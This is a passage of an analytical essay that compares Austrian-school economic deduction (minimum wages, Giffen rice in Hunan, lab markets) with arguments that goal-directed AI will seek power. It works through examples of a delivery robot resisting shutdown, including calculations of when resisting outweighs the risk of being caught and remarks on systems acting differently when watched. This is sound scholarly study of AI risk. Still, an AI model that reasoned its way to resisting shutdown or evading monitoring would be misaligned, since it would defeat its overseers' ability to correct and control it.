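Now the council sets a minimum wage of 11 euros. The owner has to pay her ten workers 11 euros anyway, so an eleventh and a twelfth cost her only 11 euros each, and she hires both. A thirteenth would cost her 17.50, so she stops at twelve. Her profit falls from 50 to 48 euros an hour, and everybody who wants to work for 11 euros has a job. If the council had chosen 16 euros, she would have lost money on every worker and closed.

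Everyone in this town acts purposefully, and the council enforces a wage above the existing one, but this puts nobody out of work. So Hoppe's law, as he words it, does not follow from the action axiom. Mises had accepted the same reasoning for sellers when he acknowledged that a price ceiling can lead a monopolist to produce more.

Few towns have only one employer, but IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* says that ordinary firms may have some of the same power if their workers can't easily change jobs. Card and Krueger considered this explanation for New Jersey and were not satisfied with it. If the restaurants had hired more people for this reason, they should have sold more meals at lower prices, but meal prices before tax rose about 4 per cent faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania. Employment also grew no faster at restaurants that had been paying bonuses for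 new recruits, a likely sign that they found it hard to hire. The dairy example shows that the law can fail, but it may not explain what happened in New Jersey.

### Lower than it would have been

A follower of Mises can accept all these figures and answer that employment is still lower than it would otherwise have been. This is the right kind of claim to make, because the effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Let E₁ be employment per restaurant in New Jersey after the increase, and E₀ what it would have been without the increase. The praxeologist holds that

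E₁ < E₀.

E₁ was 21.0. Nobody can observe E₀, but Card and Krueger in effect estimated it by assuming that New Jersey restaurants would have lost as many workers as Pennsylvania restaurants did, which gives 20.4 − 2.1 = 18.3. The praxeologist has to believe that E₀ was more than 21.0, which means that New Jersey restaurants would have grown while Pennsylvania restaurants shrank.

He may be right, and he can offer reasons that others can check. He might say that Pennsylvania had a worse recession that year, or that the survey data were poor, as Neumark and Wascher argued. He might also say that employers took the money back in other ways. Card and Krueger looked for this and found no sign that restaurants had cut free or cheap staff meals or delayed the first pay raise. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) surveys research on how employers adjust through prices, profits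 and working conditions.

But if he would maintain that E₁ < E₀ whatever the answers to these questions, he has no independent estimate of E₀ and knows only that it must be larger than whatever E₁ turns out to be. Hutchison made the same complaint about economists who never list what "other things being equal" covers. The praxeologist could rely on Hoppe's comparison with Pythagoras if the law of minimum wages followed from the axiom. The town with one dairy shows that it doesn't follow unless we add the assumption that employers cannot influence the wage they pay, and economists can investigate whether that assumption is true.

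Mises's argument from complex phenomena is still a good reason to be careful with a study of one state in one year, since something else may have happened in New Jersey that nobody noticed. It is less convincing against studies of many wage increases over several decades. To explain all of them away, the praxeologist has to suppose that hidden causes kept adding jobs in the places that raised the minimum wage, and in about the right number to conceal the loss.

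### Cheaper rice in Hunan

People have suspected exceptions to the law of demand since at least 1895, when Alfred Marshall credited the statistician Robert Giffen with the idea that poor families buy more bread when its price rises. For a long time nobody could find a convincing case. Textbooks used to cite potatoes in the Irish famine, but the Irish as a whole could hardly have eaten more potatoes after blight destroyed much of the crop. In 1966 George Stigler, a Chicago economist, treated the lack of known exceptions as persuasive evidence for the law, since any economist who found one would become famous.

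Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, looked for an example by lowering prices themselves. They chose 1,300 very poor urban households in the Chinese provinces of Hunan, where people mainly eat rice, and Gansu, where they mainly eat wheat. They randomly assigned each household to a control group or to a group that received vouchers for five months. The vouchers took 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off the price of 500 grams of the staple food, which cost about 1.20 yuan in Hunan. Before, during and after the subsidy, interviewers asked every household member what they had eaten the previous day.

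The results in Hunan depended on how much of a household's diet was rice before the experiment.

| Share of calories from rice | Change in rice eaten when its price fell by 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| All households | −0.24 per cent |
| 80 per cent or less | −0.47 per cent |
| Between 60 and 80 per cent | −0.64 per cent |
| More than 80 per cent | +0.59 per cent |

The estimate for all households is only weakly significant, but the other three are stronger. The estimate in the second row implies that a household in that group with the largest voucher would eat about 13 per cent less rice. These households could already afford enough calories, and cheaper rice left them with money for tastier food. The poorest households, who ate almost nothing but rice, ate more of it when the price fell.

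Standard consumer theory explains when this can happen. A price change affects purchases in two ways: people substitute other foods for the dearer one, and they become poorer or richer. For small changes,

price elasticity = substitution elasticity − (budget share × income elasticity).

The price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. The substitution elasticity is the same change when people also receive enough money to make up for the rise, and it cannot be positive. Suppose a family's substitution elasticity for rice is −0.2, it spends 60 per cent of its budget on rice, and it buys 1 per cent less rice when its income rises by 1 per cent. Its price elasticity is then −0.2 − (0.6 × −1) = +0.4, so it buys more rice when the price goes up. If rice took up only 10 per cent of its budget, its price elasticity would be −0.1, and it would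 buy less rice when the price went up, in line with the law of demand.

The evidence from Gansu is much weaker. Households there tended to eat more wheat when it became cheaper, as the law predicts, though the effect was not statistically significant. Jensen and Miller found the opposite pattern only in certain groups, such as households that got between 40 and 60 per cent of their calories from wheat, and they admitted that searching through many groups can turn up a result by chance. Few households in Gansu ate any meat, so most had none to cut back on when wheat became more expensive.

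A defender of the law of demand cannot easily say that other conditions changed in Hunan. Jensen and Miller chose at random which households received vouchers and compared households within the same county, so a bad harvest or a cold autumn would have affected families with and without vouchers alike. They also considered whether families had sold their vouchers, which would have made the subsidy a gift of money. Families had to sign each voucher and received only a month's supply at a time, and audits found no cheating.

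The vouchers changed the families' purchasing power, so the experiment doesn't contradict the version of the law that holds purchasing power equal. But that version is no more useful to an official in Hunan than to a mayor planning a tax on bread. A defender of the law can also say that rice is a different good for a family that can now afford meat, as Rothbard said of the egg that completes a cake. But these families bought almost only the cheapest kind of rice, both before and during the subsidy. If rice becomes a different good whenever people eat less of it at a lower price, nothing these families did could have counted against the law.

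### False, inapplicable or too small

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from running together three claims about a law. Write C for the law's conditions, R for a rise in the minimum wage and F for a fall in employment. The law is

(C and R) → F.

To say that the law is false is to claim that C and R held in some case and F did not. Hoppe states no condition about how employers compete, so the town with one dairy refutes the law as he words it. Likewise, the Hunan case counts against the claim that all people buy less of a good when its price rises, if that claim is made without further conditions.

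An economist may instead say that the law does not apply. He adds to C that employers cannot influence wages, and perhaps that they don't care about their workers' welfare. The law may then be valid, and if employment did not fall in a town, C did not hold there. This position is respectable as long as he can find out whether C holds without checking whether employment fell. For example, a researcher could count the employers in a town or ask how often workers change jobs. A councillor would want to know whether C holds in her town before she votes.

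The law may also hold but have too small an effect to matter. Suppose a town has 5,000 low-wage jobs and raises its minimum wage by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.24 it loses 120 jobs, and with an elasticity of −0.02 it loses 10. Hoppe's law is true in both cases, but a councillor might well vote against the first increase and for the second. Block accepts that praxeology can't provide such numbers. He is sure that rent control will reduce the number of apartments, but says praxeologists cannot tell us whether by 5 or 10 per cent.

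The praxeologist is also hard to refute with results near zero, because he predicts only the direction of an effect. Card and Krueger's survey could not have detected a loss of a tenth of a worker per restaurant, and Allegretto and Dube cannot rule out a tiny loss either, so he can go on believing in one. But he then has to give up the warning that made his law interesting to governments, that a minimum wage would seriously harm the people it was meant to help.

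### Markets in a laboratory

Mises thought nobody could perform laboratory experiments on human action. Vernon Smith (1999), in *Reflections on Human Action After 50 Years*, replied that economists believed this because "almost no one tried or cared." He notes that Edward Chamberlin published the first paper on market experiments in 1948, a year before *Human Action* appeared. Smith, who later shared a Nobel prize for his experiments, says that reading Mises as an engineering student was one of his reasons for becoming an economist.

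Chamberlin had his students trade with one another and concluded that the theory of competitive markets did not work. Smith changed the rules and paid participants according to how well they traded. In a typical experiment, he might privately tell a buyer that a token is worth 3 dollars to her, so that she earns 1 dollar if she buys it for 2, and tell a seller that supplying a token costs 1 dollar. The experimenter knows everyone's values and costs, so he can work out the price at which supply equals demand, but the participants can't. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone may accept.

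Smith reports that under these rules a group usually reaches the competitive price within two or three rounds and makes all the possible gains from trade. Groups of high school students, business people and US Department of Energy staff have all done this.

Mises would have welcomed the result, since he also thought that markets coordinate people who know little about each other. But nobody could have deduced it from the axiom, because Chamberlin's students also traded on purpose and did not reach the competitive price. Neither did the two dairy owners who kept overcorrecting. Experimenters can find out which rules help people learn, which is one of the premises Hayek thought economists needed to add. But they can't tell from a classroom how quickly dairy owners in a particular town will learn.

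Smith also describes an experiment on trust in which two strangers sit at computers and never learn who the other is. The first can end the game, in which case each gets 10 dollars, or pass. If he passes, the second can either keep 40 dollars and leave him nothing, or take 25 and leave him 15. If both care only about their own money and expect the same of each other, the first should never pass. Half of the first players passed, among both undergraduates and advanced graduate students. Nine of the 12 undergraduates who then had the choice left the first player 15 dollars, as did nine of the 14 graduate students.

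Smith writes that people who passed made more money on average than those who didn't. This holds for the two groups together, where passers averaged about 10.40 dollars, but the graduate students who passed averaged only 9.64 dollars and would have made more by stopping. The experiment counts against the premise that people care only about their own payments, but not against the action axiom, since a person who leaves a stranger 15 dollars also acts for a purpose.

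Lawrence White, an economist sympathetic to Mises, answered Smith in the same issue of the *Cato Journal*. He conceded that Mises's sentence about laboratories was wrong, or at least far too sweeping, though he thought Mises was mainly discussing how to explain historical events. White argued that experiments can illustrate deduced propositions and settle questions that deduction leaves open, but cannot falsify the deductions.

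Smith had gone further and argued that neuroscience had overtaken Mises's sharp distinction between purposeful and unconscious behavior. He cited a card game in which healthy players began to sweat before they switched to the safer decks, and could explain the switch only afterwards. In Mises Daily's *Meaning and Human Action*, an Austrian reply to the same issue, Gene Callahan objected that Smith had mistaken Mises's definition of rational action for a factual claim. This answers Smith on rationality, but no factual claim about the card players follows from a definition alone.

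White is right that no experiment can make a valid inference invalid. Jensen and Miller's work supports his use of consumer theory as an example of useful deduction, because the theory never implied that everyone buys less at a higher price. Economists had deduced that families who are poor, but not too poor, might buy more. Jensen and Miller needed an experiment with 1,300 households to find out whether such families exist.

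## Deriving AI behavior from goal-directedness

Jensen and Miller could test what economists had deduced by studying poor families in Hunan, but the people who first deduced how advanced AI systems would behave had no such systems to observe. They assumed these systems would be goal-directed and reasoned from there. Like the economic laws that Mises and Rothbard tried to derive from the action axiom, their conclusions need further premises, and critics have spent much of the time since identifying them.

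### An argument that assumes no malice

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". He expected such systems to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

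The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the idea in a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that a machine's intelligence places almost no limits on what its final goal can be. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making paperclips. Bostrom thought there were still three ways to predict what such machines would do. If the designers know how to give a machine the goal they want, we can ask them what goal they chose. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Even if we know nothing about its final goal, we can look for intermediate goals that would help with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this third idea instrumental convergence.

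Suppose a dairy buys a delivery robot whose only goal is that a village school gets as much milk as possible over the next ten years.

1. The robot picks whichever available action gives its goal the best prospects.
2. If it is running next year, it can deliver milk next year. If somebody has switched it off, it can't.
3. If somebody changes its goal, it will spend next year on something else, and the school will probably get less milk.
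4. If it has more money, fuel and trucks, it can still do everything it could do before, and other things as well.
5. So it has a reason to stay switched on, to keep its goal and to gather resources.

The fourth step rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Let S be the robot's options now and S′ its options with more resources. If S′ contains everything in S, then

best option in S′ ≥ best option in S,

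because the robot can always ignore the additions.

This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the robot's particular goal. We can replace the milk with paperclips or a cure for cancer, and all five steps still hold. The robot doesn't have to fear death or dislike people either. Bostrom added that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize such reasons, so we should expect the tendency to grow as AI systems become more capable.

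Bostrom allowed for exceptions. His argument for self-preservation applies only to agents with goals that concern the future. He thought software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, so keeping its goal may matter more to it than survival. He also described cases in which an agent has reason to change its goal. For example, if nobody trusts the robot enough to trade with it, it might do better to make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change.

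### A robot at a junction

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the argument into theorems about Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and examined how many different goals would make a given action optimal.

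Here is a small case. The dairy's robot has finished its last delivery and stands at a junction. On the left is a bay where staff will switch it off for good. On the right is a corridor from which it can go to the cold store, the loading dock or the garage, and stay there. Its goal gives each of these four final states a value, and only the long run counts, so the robot goes left only if shutdown has the highest value. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value,

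P(robot avoids shutdown) = 3/4.

We can also count the goals without using probabilities. If the four values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved their general result by swapping values. If shutdown is best under some goal, exchanging its value with the cold store's gives a goal that sends the robot right. Every goal that sends the robot left therefore has its own counterpart that sends it right, so at least half of all the rearrangements favor going right. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that something is true for "most" goals.

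They also defined the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent can expect to collect from there on if it acts optimally, averaged over many possible goals. If we draw each value at random between 0 and 1, a robot that has been switched off gets 0.5 on average. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three draws, which averages 0.75. (This equals the probability above only by coincidence.) So going right is usually best for the robot's goal and also gives it more power.

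Moves that lead to more power are not by definition more likely to be optimal, as Turner and colleagues showed. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power, 0.75 against 0.67, is optimal with a probability of only one third. This can happen if the more powerful position is a detour. For example, a robot might be able to go to the cold store or the dock either directly or through the garage. Going to the garage leaves all three places open as final states, but two times out of three the best one is the cold store or the dock, and then stopping at the garage wastes time.

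Their result about shutdown also covers much larger environments than the junction. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost enters a "game over" state that never changes, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. So for most ways of rewarding the states, including many unrelated to the usual score, it is best to avoid the ghost. Turner and colleagues concluded that a real agent of this kind would generally stop people from switching it off if it could. They also conjectured that it would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but wrote that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

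### How likely is each goal?

The figure of 3/4 depends on the assumption that each final state is equally likely to be the best one. Suppose the dairy trained its robot to switch off after its last delivery, and the training mostly works, so that shutdown is nine times as likely to be best as each of the rooms. Then

P(robot avoids shutdown) = (1 + 1 + 1) / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1/4.

If there are n other final states and shutdown is k times as likely as each of them to be best, the robot avoids shutdown with probability n / (n + k).

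The theorem remains true in the second case. The ninefold weight can be assigned in four ways, one for each final state, and in three of them the robot avoids shutdown with a probability of 11/12, so "most" rearrangements favor avoiding shutdown. But the dairy's robot has the fourth assignment, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely any of the others were.

Turner and colleagues noted that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. They added that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't give the agent bad incentives.

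In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes this his main objection. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swap the two values, we get a man who would rob her. There are as many swapped Thorstads as actual ones, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one, because he got his values from his upbringing and his capacity to learn what matters, not at random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of swapped versions but doesn't make him more dangerous.

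Counting also gives different answers depending on how finely we divide the states. If we paint ten parking spaces on the floor of each room and count each space as a final state, the robot's chance of avoiding shutdown rises from 75 to 97 per cent, though the robot hasn't changed. Thorstad uses the same weakness to predict a safe outcome. He imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states and the building has three rooms, the same reasoning gives the robot a 91 per cent chance of ending up in Dreamland. Thorstad says that if we believe this, we have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless. If we don't believe it, because the 30 states are too alike to count separately, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

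A defender can reply that the outcomes an agent can reach if it stays on differ in ways that matter to most goals, while being switched off is much the same however we describe it. This is a good reply for an agent whose goal concerns things in the world, such as milk in a school. But then the conclusion depends on what the agent's goal is about, and to learn that we have to look at how people train it.

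The evidence on training is mixed. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems see more varied situations. He points out that current language models can explain why hoarding keys would be silly. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it said no and gave the right moral reasons. That answer is weak evidence, since a system can describe the right thing to do without doing it. The chest example is also weak evidence about advanced systems, because the agent was so simple.

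The philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that a system's desires are drawn at random and uses decision theory to work out what would follow. As Thorstad reports his results, such agents do tend to prefer choices that keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might not keep options open, since it leaves fewer others to interact with. Similarly, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to smash it at once, because it can't unsmash it. The same tendency may sometimes protect people, although a robot might also keep its options open by locking people in.

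### Horizon, ability and cost

At the junction, the robot can avoid shutdown just by turning right. A real robot might have to deceive its owners or break a lock, and they might catch it. Whether avoiding shutdown is worth the effort and risk depends on several things besides the robot's goal.

One is how much the future counts. Suppose the robot gets 1 unit of reward for every day on which it is running, and resisting shutdown today would cost it 10 units. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before it, all the days from tomorrow on are together worth

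γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.8, this comes to 4 units, and the robot lets itself be switched off. If γ is 0.95, it comes to 19, and the robot resists. Bostrom's condition that a goal must extend into the future is a matter of degree, and the theorem about Pac-Man assumes the extreme case in which only the long-run average counts. Another theorem by Turner and colleagues holds for any γ but requires environments with much stricter symmetries.

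Another premise is that the robot can use the options it has. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their theorems concern agents that always find the best policy, and they admit that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They describe an agent that faces an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to certain valuable states. It could reach those states in theory but will never find them in practice, so it has more power in a place with fewer options that it knows how to use. The existence of an escape may therefore matter little to a weak system, but the premise is closer to being true for a very capable one.

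Bostrom's thesis is about means that "increase the chances" of a goal, and whether a means does so depends on the alternative. If nobody else would deliver milk to the school, the robot's survival may raise the chance of delivery from 10 to 95 per cent. But suppose the dairy wants to switch it off because a newer robot delivers 99 per cent of the time. Then shutdown is better for the school, and a robot whose goal is that the school gets its milk, whoever delivers it, has no reason to resist, even though its goal reaches just as far into the future as before.

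The cost of failure matters as well. Suppose the new robot is no better than the old one, and the school would get 80 per cent of its milk after a shutdown. If the old robot resists successfully, the school gets all of its milk. If the staff catch it, they suspend deliveries for months, and the school gets only 50 per cent. With an even chance of success, resisting gives

½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 75 per cent,

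so the robot does better to comply. With a 70 per cent chance it gives 85, and the robot does better to resist. Its owners can change this calculation by keeping better watch or by making sure that deliveries continue after a shutdown. A more capable robot can change it too, by becoming harder to catch.

Some of these premises therefore do not weaken the argument. Better systems will probably plan further ahead, find more of their options and resist more successfully, which would make them more like the agents Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. This forecast may well be right, but it doesn't follow from goal-directedness.

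### From useful to worth any price

Thorstad thinks that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence joins two claims that we should keep apart. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Bostrom writes that the first implies the second. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

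To get from there to an existential catastrophe, we need a third and much stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not support this claim, because they show at most that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. That would explain why a system already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to take over. He adds that seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, only means getting into a better position to achieve one's goals, and that an agent can do this to save the whales.

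The objection works against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof of catastrophe. But the bank example only helps if AI systems have something like Thorstad's scruples. If the robot's only goal is to get milk for the school, no other goal holds it back, and its owners would have to rely on locks and monitoring. So the premise that matters here is that the system has only one goal, or that its other goals count for little against its main one.

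Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, criticizes the pessimistic argument about AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. In that argument, as he describes it, developers train a system on a great variety of tasks, gaining power helps with many of them, and so the system learns to seek power in general and then does so in the real world. Amodei calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for definitive proof. He thinks one of its most important hidden assumptions, that an AI model pursues a single, narrow goal in a clean way, is wrong. According to him, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more complicated psychologically. They inherit many humanlike "personas" from the human writing they train on, and later training seems mostly to select among these. Developers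 can also teach a model how to do its tasks, so that it doesn't have to work out the means from the end.

Amodei heads an AI company, so he has an interest in the view that his products are not bound to be dangerous, but he does not conclude that they are safe. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and describes ways it could arise without instrumental convergence. A model might have read so many stories about rebellious machines that it behaves like one. It might conclude that it is in a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else, or that the way humans treat animals justifies killing people. It might also just have a power-hungry personality. He thinks we need to assume only that some of the strange behaviors that training produces will be persistent and destructive, and that developers can't reliably control them.

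Amodei's argument is weaker than Omohundro's and harder to refute, because it does not predict what most systems will do. It is also less informative than Bostrom's, which identified specific behaviors to look for. A developer who accepts Amodei's argument has to look for any kind of misbehavior and test each system, because she has no general way to predict which ones will go wrong.

### Plans or minds?

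Defenders of instrumental convergence reply to both Thorstad and Amodei that the convergence is a fact about plans, not about the psychology of machines. Suppose we list every plan that would cure all cancers within a year. Most would probably involve gaining control of a great many laboratories, computers and people, because that is how anyone gets so much done so fast. This is true whether or not an AI system has a personality. On this view, a system that is good enough at finding plans that work will find dangerous ones.

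They are right that the world determines which plans would work and what a system gives up by choosing a safer one. But their claim differs from Bostrom's. He claimed that one plan, such as staying switched on, serves most goals, while they claim that most plans for achieving one very ambitious goal are dangerous. Neither claim is enough to predict which plan a given system will carry out. If 990 of 1,000 successful plans do serious harm, a system that picks one at random will do serious harm 99 per cent of the time. But picking at random is only one way of choosing, and a system that rejects seriously harmful plans still has ten left.

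The safer plans may work less often. Say that the best harmful plan succeeds with a probability of 95 per cent and the best harmless plan with 90 per cent. Let G be the value the system places on success and H the weight it gives to the harm. It chooses the harmless plan if

0.90 × G > 0.95 × G − H, that is, if H > 0.05 × G.

The gap of 5 percentage points depends on the world, while the weight H is a property of the system. If no harmless plan can succeed, the task itself is dangerous and people should not set it. If the gap is small, even a modest aversion to harm is enough to make the system choose a harmless plan. The defenders' claim is most convincing when the gap is large, but someone has to show that the gap is large for the tasks people will actually give to AI systems.

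An AI assistant that writes software, for example, might be able to work out that first taking over every computer in the building would make it more certain to finish an accounting program. But its developers may have rewarded it for writing good code rather than for making sure, by whatever means, that the program gets written. It could then understand the argument for taking over the computers and still go on writing code, much as a person can admit that robbing a bank would pay for a holiday and still not rob one.

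Defenders can answer that such restraint will not last. A system that considers every means will sometimes achieve more than one that doesn't, so at least one company will be tempted to build it. And training that rewards only success will tend to favor any plan that succeeds, including plans that do harm where nobody is looking. Both fears are reasonable. The first is a claim about how competing companies behave. The second is a claim about training, and researchers can test it by rewarding systems only for success and checking how they succeeded.

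## What the two derivations share and where they part

An economist who deduces that a price floor leaves milk unsold reasons in much the same way as a researcher who deduces that a delivery robot will resist shutdown. Nobody seems to have compared their arguments in print. The nearest thing may be *Even Advanced Technology Cannot Explain Human Action or Predict Markets* (2017), by the Austrian economist Richard Ebeling for the Foundation for Economic Education. Ebeling thought that a robot able to solve problems nobody had programmed it for would no longer be a mere "calculating machine", and that even its makers could not fully predict it, just as nobody can fully predict a person. He did not ask whether the laws of economics would apply to such a robot.

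Ebeling expected a machine with a mind of its own to be hard to predict, while Omohundro and Bostrom thought goals would make a machine's behavior easier to predict. Both can be right, because a machine's goal may make the outcome predictable without making each action predictable. For example, a dairy may not know which route its delivery robot will take but still be confident that the milk will arrive.

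### A premise that fits almost anything

Mises could fit a ranking to whatever the farmer did from Monday to Wednesday, and we can do the same with a robot. Suppose it lets the staff switch it off. If we say that it values shutdown at 1 and everything else at 0, it has maximized its goal. If it parks in the garage instead, we can move the 1 to the garage. For any behavior b, the rule

U(b) = 1, and U(anything else) = 0

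describes an agent that does b in pursuit of a goal. So the bare claim that a robot pursues some goal rules out nothing.

Bostrom's argument also needs the robot's goal to concern the future and to stay the same long enough for the robot to plan around it. Mises refused to assume that people's goals stay the same, so the farmer's odd choices don't contradict his axiom. The AI argument has to assume stability, because if the robot's ranking might change at any moment, we have no reason to expect anything of it next week.

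Both deductions also need premises about beliefs and circumstances, and both leave room for excuses when a prediction fails.

| | Milk goes unsold under a price floor | A robot resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Households want less milk when it costs more | The robot's goal reaches past the shutdown, and no other goal outweighs it |
| Beliefs | Dairies expect to sell what they bring | The robot recognizes that shutdown would harm its goal |
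| Circumstances | Nobody gives away loaves or vouchers | The robot can get past the staff, and no equally good robot will replace it |
| Excuse if the prediction fails | Other things were not equal | The robot was not advanced enough, or it was hiding its intentions |

The excuses may be true. A weak system may fail to resist shutdown only because it does not understand what is happening, and researchers can test what it understands. But if the only sign that a system is not "sufficiently advanced" is that it allowed the shutdown, the prediction can never fail. Claims about hidden intentions can also be tested. If a robot behaves well while the staff watch it, they can leave it apparently alone and see what it does. But if a theorist says beforehand that good behavior would then only prove the robot had noticed the cameras, the claim is no longer testable.

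Critics of the AI argument face a similar temptation to attribute every case of a system resisting shutdown to confusing instructions or to stories in its training data. These explanations are also worth testing, for instance by rewriting the instructions and running the system again.

Some philosophers state their added premises openly. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are drawn at random, and acknowledges that it is fair to doubt this. Rothbard also listed his postulates, but he thought them too obvious to need testing.

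### Who acts, and how anyone knows

Mises limited praxeology in a way that seems to exclude AI. In the second chapter of *Human Action*, he wrote that it deals only with human action, and he claimed no knowledge of how subhuman or superhuman beings act. He thought we know what action is "because we are men", so we can't learn about a different kind of being by reflecting on ourselves.

Later in the chapter he went further and said that the concepts of praxeology become nonsensical outside the conditions of human life. His main example is an almighty God. A being acts only if something dissatisfies it, and it keeps acting only if it cannot remove its dissatisfaction permanently. An almighty being could, so it would have no use for means.

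This argument doesn't apply to any machine that engineers could build. Even a very capable AI system would have limited time, energy and computing power, so using them for one purpose would mean giving up another. Bostrom's argument depends on these limits, since a system that already had everything it needed would have no reason to gather more. The logic of choice therefore seems to apply to robots as well as farmers, if the robots have ends. Mises's method cannot establish that they do, because nobody can learn a robot's aims by examining her own mind.

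In a passage on instincts, Mises used the word "quasi-action" for a doubtful case, animal behavior that serves a purpose although observers find no trace of a conscious mind behind it. He thought people who study animals can't do without ideas such as purpose and success, but he called this a makeshift and said that the word "instinct" explains nothing. An economist could describe AI systems in the same way, as long as they did not claim to be certain.

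Even with human beings, Mises seems to have relied on experience to find out who acts. Israel Kirzner, his doctoral student, recalled in 2001 that he had asked Mises how anyone can know that other people are purposeful. According to the blog post *mises and empiricism* (2014), which is hostile to Mises, he replied that we know it by observation, which greatly surprised Kirzner. *Was Mises Right* gives a stronger version, in which Mises said that the action axiom itself came from "experience". Kirzner's first book had traced the axiom to introspection.

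One man's memory of a conversation is weak evidence, especially when the retellings differ. But the milder version agrees with the first chapter of *Human Action*, where Mises wrote that daily experience proves that our fellow men act as we do. Kirzner's conclusion that Mises was less extreme than his reputation is more convincing than the blog's conclusion that Mises was confused, because someone can know by reflection what it is to act and still need observation to find out who acts.

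If this is right, an economist who applies a theorem to the households in a town relies on observation, just as a researcher does when judging whether a robot has goals. The economist's observations are much better, since she has known people all her life.

### What the agent wants

Mises left the content of action to historians. In the second chapter he says that a person's inheritance and surroundings determine both her ends and the means she chooses. Praxeology studies only the form that all actions share. So economists can say that the farmer gives something up when she mends the fence, whatever her goal is.

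Bostrom also tried to leave final goals open, but he wanted to predict which means agents would choose. Under Mises's division, that is a question for historians. Suppose a dairy owns three robots with the same abilities and plans to switch them all off tonight.

- One has the goal that the school gets its milk, whoever delivers it.
- One has the goal that it delivers the milk itself.
- One has the goal of carrying out whatever instructions the staff give that day.

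All three robots are goal-directed, but only the second has a reason to resist if a good replacement arrives tomorrow. To predict what a robot will do, the dairy has to know how the robot's makers trained it and what goal it acquired. A praxeologist can ignore such questions because his theorems do not depend on the answers.

### Certainties and tendencies

Rothbard claimed that the theorems of economics are absolutely true. Omohundro only predicted drives that would appear unless someone counteracted them, and Bostrom expected a broad range of agents to seek the same means, so a single robot that lets its owners switch it off would not refute either of them.

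A claim about a tendency can still be easy to test if it comes with a number. At the junction, three quarters of the possible goals led the robot to avoid shutdown. Someone might predict from this that each newly trained robot has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding it. If a laboratory then trained ten robots and only two avoided shutdown, we should reject the prediction, because the chance of two or fewer doing so would be about one in 2,400 if it were right. This calculation assumes that the ten results are independent, which is doubtful if the laboratory trained all the robots on the same data.

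A tendency stated without a number is as hard to refute as a law with an open-ended ceteris paribus clause. Thorstad's objection that no leading defense establishes a strong enough version of instrumental convergence is partly about this problem.

### Running the same system twice

Mises objected that nobody can change one thing and keep everything else the same. This is true of towns but not of software, so by his own standard the study of software belongs with the natural sciences.

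A researcher can copy an AI model, give both copies the same task, and change one sentence in one copy's instructions. Card and Krueger had to estimate how many workers New Jersey restaurants would have employed without the higher minimum wage, whereas the AI researcher can run the copy without the change. Models often choose their words partly at random, but she can account for this by running each version many times. If she has access, she can also read the stored numbers that produce the model's answer.

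Her experiments can test only existing systems, while the argument concerns more capable ones. A capable system may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere.

### How hard do models try?

The argument about the milk robot begins with the premise that it picks whichever available action gives its goal the best prospects. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how far language models do this. A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate the two, they defined goal-directedness as

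GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

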